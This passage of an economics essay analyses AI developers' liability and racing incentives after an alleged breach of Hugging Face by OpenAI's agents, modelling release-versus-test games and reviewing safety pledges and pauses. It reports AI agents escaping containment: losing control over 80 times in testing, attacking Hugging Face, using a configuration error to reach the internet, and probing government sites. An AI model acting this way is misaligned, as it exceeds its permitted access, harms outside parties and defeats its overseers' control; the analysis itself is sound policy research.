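Hugging Face still didn't sue. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a complete record of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27 (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026), although Delangue later said the talks were going well. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that Delangue preferred cooperation and said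 a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long fight with the largest developers. If a company in that position won't sue, individual victims of AI-enabled crime are even less likely to.

OpenAI did bear some of the cost. It used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) collected estimates that valued this time at between $4 million and $15 million, some of which may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget. The company also slowed its research to improve security, and risked its reputation while preparing to sell shares to the public. It is unclear how these costs compare with the harm to others. The $100 million was for building better defences and was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses.

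Delangue told Forlini that constantly monitoring the logs of AI agents seemed like "101", and wondered why any leading developer would not do it. If monitoring costs that little, going without it may have been a mistake even counting only OpenAI's own costs and benefits. In that case, the breach would be better evidence that OpenAI misjudged the risk than that it ignored a risk to strangers, and making OpenAI pay more for the harm might have changed little.

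California took a harsher view and sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 separate cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

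A state can sue when the victims are too scattered, poor or cautious to do so. California claims, among other things, that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a considerable number of people. To support this claim, the state argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, an argument close to the social cost-benefit test.

The remedies are less closely tied to the harm. California wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. The state also asks for court-ordered changes and for any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. Losing those profits could matter more, because a developer that expects to lose whatever it gains by skipping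 a precaution has no reason to skip it, even if nobody can measure the harm. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) covers a separate suit that also seeks to prevent a repeat. OpenAI calls that suit meritless.

OpenAI had called the breach a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson Drew Pusateri responds to Bonta that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its controls, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Anthropic looked for cases of its own and found three, which gives that last point some support. But under Posner's reasoning in *Rodi Yachts*, similar lapses at other developers are a weak defence. Because Hugging Face had no part in the test,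 those lapses are little evidence that better containment would have cost more than it was worth.

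## Does competition push developers below the safety they would choose together?

OpenAI said in its reply to California that every major AI lab has had trouble containing its agents. One possible reason is that no developer dares to stop and fix the problem while the others carry on. This would be a race to the bottom, in which rivals each take less care than they would choose if they could decide together.

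A developer in a race to the bottom is unhappy with its own level of care and would gladly slow down if everyone else did too. The complaint about competition therefore differs from the one about harm to strangers, because a developer that ignores strangers may be content with its level of care. Almost all the support for it comes from economic theory, so the strength of the complaint about competition depends on that theory's assumptions.

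### Release now or test first

Choi and colleagues also model two identical rivals, each of which can release its system immediately or test it first, as their lone developer could. The rivals use similar methods, so if one system is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. At a correlation (ρ) of 0 the two risks are independent, and at 1 the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Developers that sell at the same time normally split the market, the profit and any liability equally. But if one releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of more than half after the other arrives.

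Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe and liability is 9.5 times the profit from a safe release. The correlation is 0.5, the first mover keeps 70% of the market, the test catches every unsafe system, and the two periods count equally. If the profit from a safe release is 1, a developer releasing alone in the first period expects to lose 0.05 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9.5 = −0.05). Releasing would also reveal nothing that the test would not, so a developer without a rival would test first.

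With a rival, early release also wins market share. This matters only if both systems are safe, since otherwise at most one of them is on sale in the second period. If λ is the chance that a system is unsafe, the probability that both are safe is

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ) = 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855

In that case the early developer keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%. Pre-emption is therefore worth 0.855 × 0.2, or about 0.17, which is more than three times the expected loss. The table shows what one developer expects to earn over both periods.

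| Its own choice | If the rival releases early | If the rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Test first | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff from releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and get 0.45 each, although they would get 0.47 each if both tested. Choi and colleagues prove that, with a perfect test, this happens whenever the gain from pre-emption exceeds the expected loss from releasing early.

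The race harms society more than it harms the developers. If consumers gain 3 from a safe system and an unsafe one causes harm of 38, liability of 9.5 would make a lone developer choose as society would want. At that level of liability, competition causes society's entire loss of 0.2, of which the developers together bear only 0.05.

### What the race depends on

The outcome depends largely on how much of the market the first mover keeps. With the other numbers unchanged, if that share is above about 56%, each developer does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. If it is below about 53%, both developers test. Between those figures, each does better by matching the other's choice.

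Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large advantage. Early users supply data that improves the product, a better model speeds up research on the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. But they also cite the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when learning soon levels off.

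The market shares in the surveys described earlier don't show how much a product gains from being early and how much from being good. ChatGPT, which popularised AI chatbots, led among American consumers, but Google's later product, Gemini, was slightly ahead at the largest companies.

Correlation has little effect in this example. Raising it from 0 to 1 makes it more likely that both systems are safe and will have to compete, but this increases the gain from pre-emption only from 0.162 to 0.18. Correlation has a larger effect when the risk is higher.

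Competition also changes the outcome only when the chance that a system is unsafe is between 9.5% and about 12.6%. Below that range, the developers would release early even if they decided together. Above it, early release loses so much that neither would do it even if the other did. Raising the first mover's share to 90% raises the upper limit only to about 15%. If liability is close to the right level, this sort of race can't explain why developers would release a system they thought 30% likely to be unsafe. Low liability could explain it without any race, as the case of the lone developer showed.

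The choice developers would make together is not always best for everyone else, either. Suppose courts set liability at 11, too high for this example, and the risk is 9%. Two developers deciding together would test first, although society would gain more from an early release. Competition leads them to release early, which offsets the courts' error.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make developers move too slowly. When risks are correlated, a developer can learn about its own system by watching its rival's, so each has a reason to wait and let the other take the risk of going first. Hemel's tug owners were similarly tempted to let someone else pay for the study.

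Suppose each system is 60% likely to be unsafe, and the systems are either all unsafe or all safe. The test catches 75% of unsafe systems, liability is only as large as the profit from a safe release, and the first developer to release keeps 60% of the market. The expected earnings are then as follows.

| Its own choice | If the rival releases early | If the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | 0.10 | 0.04 |
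| Wait | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Now waiting is better whatever the rival does, so both developers wait and earn 0.07, although they would earn 0.10 if both released. A better test or a stronger first-mover advantage would make this outcome less likely.

Choi and colleagues work out where each problem can occur when liability equals the profit and both periods count equally. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market, a race to the bottom is the main concern when the risk is between 50% and about 58%. From there to about 73%, too much waiting is the main concern. Above 73%, nobody releases early, with or without competition. (The boundaries depend on how firms behave when more than one outcome is stable. Choi and colleagues assume here that they settle on the one they both prefer.)

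"Too much waiting" here means more than is best for the developers' profits. If the possible harm is large enough and the periods count equally, society is best off when neither developer releases early. In that case, a developer that holds back only to let its rival take the risk is still making the right choice for society.

### More firms, more speed

In Choi and colleagues' model, the only precaution is delay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead looks at how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first but leaves less for making the system safe. Every precaution therefore slows a firm's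 development. Even an audit that doesn't delay a launch uses staff and computing power that could have gone into making the next model.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues then divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Tsoy found that competition among businesses such as travel agencies can increase their spending on safety, but in those businesses a safer product has lower costs and attracts customers. In the race to AGI, safety spending only makes a firm less likely to win.

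The most surprising result is that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that level, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

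In a simplified example, two firms are deciding whether to compete to build AGI. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −100 to each firm, and AGI has a 60% chance of being catastrophic. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. A firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI expects −60. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects −40, the average of −20 and −60. Each firm therefore does better by joining than by letting its rival build AGI alone, although both would prefer that nobody built it.

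This assumes that a second competitor doesn't make AGI more dangerous. If it does, the firm has a reason to stay out only if its entry raises the chance of catastrophe from 60% to more than about 73%. A firm may therefore enter even when it knows that doing so makes catastrophe more likely.

The example also suggests that the people who run an AI company may be unable to avoid a catastrophe by being careful themselves, which bears on the earlier objection that it would hurt them too. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) makes this argument mathematically for a race between the United States and China. If a catastrophe would harm both countries whoever deploys AGI, that harm appears on both sides of the comparison between leading and following, and cancels out. Tan concludes that accidents short of catastrophe, even serious ones, would not slow the race.

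The cancellation is exact only if a country's choice doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing. Waiting becomes attractive again if second place is valuable or if the leader must pay for more of the damage itself. Second place is worth a great deal in today's market. Claude has far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT, yet investors valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion. Tan's assumption may suit a future in which one AI system gives its owner lasting dominance, but it doesn't describe the competition to sell chatbots and coding agents.

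In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are racing. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger if many firms are racing but increase it if few are.

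Reducing the number of firms can also help. So can a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, partly because it encourages private firms to be more careful. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each of these measures improves welfare only in some circumstances.

A firm caught in such a race could sincerely want rules that bind everyone. That would explain why some executives warn about AI and call for regulation while spending billions to build it. But calls for regulation alone are weak evidence of a race, since joint rules can also keep out smaller competitors.

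### Should anyone help the laggards?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) traces the modelling of AI races to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Much of the later research is about how to make the race less dangerous.

- Han and colleagues (2021) compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both can reduce risk, but taxes can also suppress too much innovation.
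- Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a leader may gain by sharing some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race, provided the two are not too close.
- Emery-Xu and colleagues (2022) found that making developers' capabilities public usually reduces risk. The exception is a very intense race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.
- *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a pledge by firms to share the profits of winning. Firms often still want to take part after learning how they compare with their rivals, which makes an early pledge more credible.

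Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when computing power becomes cheaper for some or all developers. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its odds of not causing a disaster are

s = A × X^α / p^θ

where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is its system's performance and A is a constant. Performance in turn grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. The exponent θ measures the trade-off between performance and safety. If θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

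Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they fall to about 7.6 to 1, even though the developer spends twice as much on safety. For identical developers, cheaper computing therefore increases safety when the trade-off is weak and reduces it when the trade-off is strong.

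The strength of the trade-off also determines whether it is wise to subsidise a developer that has fallen behind because it is less productive. When the trade-off is weak, developers stay careful even if they are evenly matched, so a subsidy can help. When it is strong, closing the gap encourages both to be less careful. It is then better to subsidise the leader, who can stay ahead while still being careful. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off is more likely.

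A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because nobody else can compete, but a small one may increase the danger. Subsidising a developer that takes safety only somewhat more seriously than its rivals also often increases the danger. These results assume that the prize for winning is fixed, so the favoured developer gains nothing from going faster than it needs to.

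This advice conflicts with that of Choi and colleagues, who recommend weakening the first-mover advantage by, for example, supporting open-weight models. In their model, the second product to arrive can still share the market, so a developer loses less by waiting if the first mover's advantage is smaller. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, only one developer wins, so a stronger challenger can make the leader hurry. A government would need to know which situation it faced to tell whether helping laggards would make AI safer.

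Even a compulsory delay might not help. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, considers a rule that makes developers wait after announcing that a model is finished. If they can't improve the model during the wait, they announce it sooner and release a worse one. A minimum standard for the model avoids this problem, if the regulator can define one.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

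In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The example in which two developers skip testing is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to test would therefore need enforcement, because each developer would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

Some critics say that the race to build very powerful AI doesn't fit this description. A catastrophe would hit the winner too, so a developer that considered the technology dangerous enough would not want to continue if its rivals stopped. The race would then be a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each will join the hunt if the others do, but will otherwise catch a rabbit alone. Everyone racing and everyone stopping are both stable outcomes, and developers that trusted one another could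 stop without anyone forcing them to.

The two games differ in what a developer would do if it knew its rivals had stopped. In the testing example, the developer's choice depends on liability.

| Liability | What the two developers do |
|---|---|
| Below 9 | Both release early, as they would if they decided together |
| 9 to 10.7 | Both release early, though both would gain by testing (a prisoner's dilemma) |
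| 10.7 to 12.4 | Each copies what it expects the other to do (a stag hunt) |
| Above 12.4 | Both test |

The critics are right that a race is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma, but a modest change in the stakes can make it one.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with two statements from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

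Amodei's preference is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because players in both prefer a general pause to a general race. Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt better, since the question assumed that the others would stop, though advocating a pause is much easier than pausing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the danger disappears only when both have stopped. While the risk is low, each firm keeps advancing regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other will. The race can therefore go from resembling a prisoner's dilemma to resembling a stag hunt as the technology becomes more dangerous.

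A firm continues to pursue progress until the yearly rate of disaster exceeds the proportional growth in profit from another year of progress. If progress would raise its profit at a rate of 50% a year, the firm continues until the disaster rate reaches 50% a year, which is about a 39% chance in any one year. This alarming level of risk follows from the assumption that the firm loses only its profits in a disaster.

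People who also cared about their own lives or anyone else's would stop sooner. Under the one-period rule for a lone developer, someone who considered a catastrophe nine times as bad as success was good would stop at a 10% risk of catastrophe. The critics' argument is therefore strongest if developers believe the risk is high or give a catastrophe far more weight than lost profits.

Even in a stag hunt, firms may fail to stop. If firms learn of a rival's decision only after a long delay, the one that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the average wait for a disaster is one year if time is measured in years. Firms can then be locked into racing forever only if they take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Stopping is so valuable when a disaster is this close that even slow news of a rival's decision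 is enough to prevent an endless race.

Distrust can do more damage, because each firm may fear that its rival will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years in learning of a stop, the firms always race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other would ever stop. If each thinks the chance is 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever. A less dangerous technology would give the firms less reason to stop, and at a low enough risk they would continue however much they trusted each other.

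Finding out sooner what a rival is doing does not always help firms stop. A firm can be more confident that its rival will soon see it stop and follow, but it also loses less by continuing until the rival stops first.

The research organisation RAND similarly argues from its own model that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks. Each developer must be worried about the risks, know that the others are worried too, and know that they know it is worried.

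### Models without measurements

None of these models uses estimates from data on AI developers. Fudenberg and Koh chose their numbers to illustrate the results, and Jensen and colleagues calculated what developers would do under a range of assumed values. No good study has measured how much market share a developer permanently loses by releasing a month late, how closely rivals' risks are correlated, or how much a given precaution slows a developer down.

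The models weaken the argument that the fact that rival developers choose similarly weak precautions shows that stronger ones aren't worthwhile. Two developers in a race to the bottom would make the same choice, even though each would prefer that both be more careful. The models show only that this is possible, so they don't establish whether real developers are in that position.

Some of the missing numbers would be hard to get. Qi suggests checking whether release dates cluster, but they might cluster because developers get new chips at about the same time. The trade-off between performance and safety is also uncertain. Jensen and colleagues point to evidence that results on some safety tests improve predictably with computing power, as performance does, but they found far less research on safety than on performance.

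The lasting value of an early release may be easier to estimate, because developers often launch similar models within weeks of each other. A study of these launches would have to separate the effect of timing from differences in price and quality. In the testing example, both developers would test if being first added less than about three percentage points to a developer's later market share.

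## What do developers' promises and conduct reveal about their incentives?

Until someone measures those effects, some of the best evidence about competition comes from what developers promise and do. If competition keeps them from taking precautions, they should be willing to accept some jointly that they would refuse alone.

### What Anthropic promised to do alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back its models if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what other developers did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy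 models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blames a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

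Anthropic's two lists show that it recommends more for the whole industry than it promises to do alone. For a model that could help experts make new biological weapons, the company promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, but it recommends that all developers have safeguards and security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. We would expect this difference from a developer in a race to the bottom.

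Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
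| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

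The second promise is the clearest offer to do more if rivals do, but a single careless rival releases Anthropic from it. If there were five such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the condition, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. Anthropic also judges for itself whether they have met it, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know. So the promise could be sincere and still never take effect.

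Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy because it expected that a developer would end up pausing alone while careless rivals pulled ahead, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nonetheless believe the company broke its word. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disputed whether such pledges were ever meant to bind a company whose rivals ignored them.

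### When a lone precaution does little good

Anthropic's argument is about more than lost profit. Suppose two developers sell equally capable models, and criminals use them to cause harm valued at 10. A safeguard costs each developer 3. If only one adds it, most of the criminals switch to the other model and the harm falls only to 8, so society spends 3 to prevent 2 of harm. If both add it, society spends 6 to prevent all 10. A developer acting alone would therefore be right to decline the safeguard even under a social cost-benefit test, but the industry as a whole would fail that test if both declined.

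This reasoning applies only where one company's model can replace another's, so it does not cover accidents inside a developer's own laboratory. Better containment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face whatever other developers were doing. A developer in a race may still skip containment to save time, but it can't say the precaution would have made no difference.

Rivals may also depend on the leader more than Anthropic's argument implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their releases back, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. This effect would be weaker if only one American company held back, since Chinese companies could still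 copy the others.

### Pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company says it will delay deployment or add safeguards if a model poses an unacceptable risk, until the risk is lower. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

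The other two companies also considered competitors in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk. That promise might not cover a model that only matched what a rival already offered.

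The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited competitors' behaviour. This fits the theory of a race, in which each company's caution depends on what its rivals do. However, a company that never wanted to pause would also find it convenient to make its pledge depend on its competitors.

### Three delays in 2026

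OpenAI then stopped some of its work twice without waiting for anyone. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little or no human guidance.

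Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework.

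OpenAI's second pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites. When training resumed, OpenAI kept the models offline.

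In August, OpenAI accepted monitoring and containment costs that it had not accepted before. There is no sign that competition had eased since June, so competition was probably not the only obstacle. Either the company had underestimated the risk, or the breach made it expect more trouble from courts, governments and customers. However, in a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that the pause hurt the company's competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground.

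Anthropic announced the third delay on November 30, moving the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend), and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

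In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The November delay had no such condition, so Anthropic could be at least this cautious without its rivals.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay shows much, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic had told investors in a prospectus in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. That makes the dates a little more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means the delay wasn't new in November. Anthropic had released two new models three weeks earlier, so the delay did not hold up its current products.

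Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this does not show that investors thought caution was profitable. A major group of share indexes was adding the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, and careful investors already knew about the delay.

### What six weeks achieves

The delay may have been a small sacrifice for Anthropic because it had little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that effect. Its median estimate, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Research continues in the meantime, so most of the lost time is recovered. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

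That figure measures only time, not whatever Anthropic does to make the next model safer while it waits. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to add more than 100 others, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. If that work prevents the theft of a dangerous model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. No good study has measured its effect on safety.

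Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive proposes a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for a rule kept throughout the time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
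|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying alone | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, proposed for every frontier developer | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for AI far beyond human ability: a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They use the same underlying model, so this isn't independent confirmation. They explain that developers would keep using their best existing AI model during the wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

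Amodei is thus willing to try waiting about two weeks alone and would accept two or three months if everyone had to wait. If the proposal is sincere, the difference roughly measures how much caution competition prevents. Even the longer wait is shorter than he thinks is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

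### Letting outsiders in

In the same September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, whatever its rivals did, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. He left common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress to agreements among companies, and some of those agreements would need government support to be legal.

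Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI soon made the same commitment about evaluators. Neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. Even so, two leading developers began admitting such evaluators, though no law required it, within months of the Future of Life Institute's finding that safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. That weakens the argument that developers had gone without closer outside scrutiny because it was not worth its cost, although the summer's incidents may have made such scrutiny more valuable.

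Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but the spread of embedded evaluators is consistent with it. Imitation should work best for precautions that take a developer little time, and it has not led developers to pause together.

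### Calls for regulation and positions on bills

Supporting regulation in general commits a company to nothing, so its position on a particular bill that might pass is better evidence of its incentives. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have bound competitors too, so a developer kept from safer practices only by competition had reason to welcome it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic secured amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

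The opposition casts doubt on the claim that competition limits companies' caution, but it doesn't disprove it, because a company can want common rules and still think a particular bill is badly written. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks instead of individual states. That objection would be more convincing from a company that then backed a federal bill with similar duties.

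By October 2026 OpenAI was urging governments to act quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that "shift incentives". The company made detailed proposals on cybersecurity and promised others on the pace of development. In a later post, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate before passing agreed limits, but did not define the first limit. The Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

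Some critics think developers want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", but the reporter Albergotti (2025) thought the company's leaders were sincere in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

The details of Amodei's proposals are better evidence than anyone's impression of his sincerity. He would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws than the federal government, and keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with every regulation. A company using regulation to protect itself would normally want the opposite on all three. But Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so making them compulsory would cost some rivals more. He also supports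 three chip export bills that would hold back Chinese competitors at little cost to Anthropic, though they also serve his stated aim of keeping authoritarian governments from leading in AI.

### Telling the explanations apart

A company might loosen a pledge because it now thinks the danger is smaller. Anthropic did this in 2024, when it stopped treating a certain level of ability to operate and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, explaining that models at that level would not need them. It gave no such reason for dropping its pause pledge in 2026, and Amodei's warnings have since become more urgent, so a lower estimate of the risk is a poor explanation for that change. OpenAI's pauses both followed new evidence, which fits a higher estimate of the risk well.

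It is hard to tell a real coordination problem from an excuse, because in both cases a company says it would do more if others did. A company with a real coordination problem should adopt a precaution once its rivals verifiably do, and should already be taking precautions that don't put it at a competitive disadvantage, whereas a company making excuses will find a new reason to wait. Anthropic's six-week delay and its evaluators are some evidence that it isn't making excuses, but both are small sacrifices compared with a long pause.

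Companies' reactions to draft laws could help expose rules meant to burden competitors. One sign would be a developer that supports a bill when it restricts others but opposes it once amendments impose equal costs on the developer. Another would be a developer that asks for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting regulation.

If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait and let embedded evaluators confirm it, Anthropic could extend its own wait towards the 60 days it wants from everyone, with less fear of losing ground. If it still didn't, competition would be a less convincing explanation for its limits.

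## Would stronger precautions be worth their cost?

Competition does little harm if it stops developers from taking a precaution that is poor value. The social cost-benefit test, like the Hand formula, requires an estimate of the harm a precaution would prevent. The worst disasters that AI might cause have never happened, so economists start from what people would pay to avoid them.

### What a lower risk of death is worth

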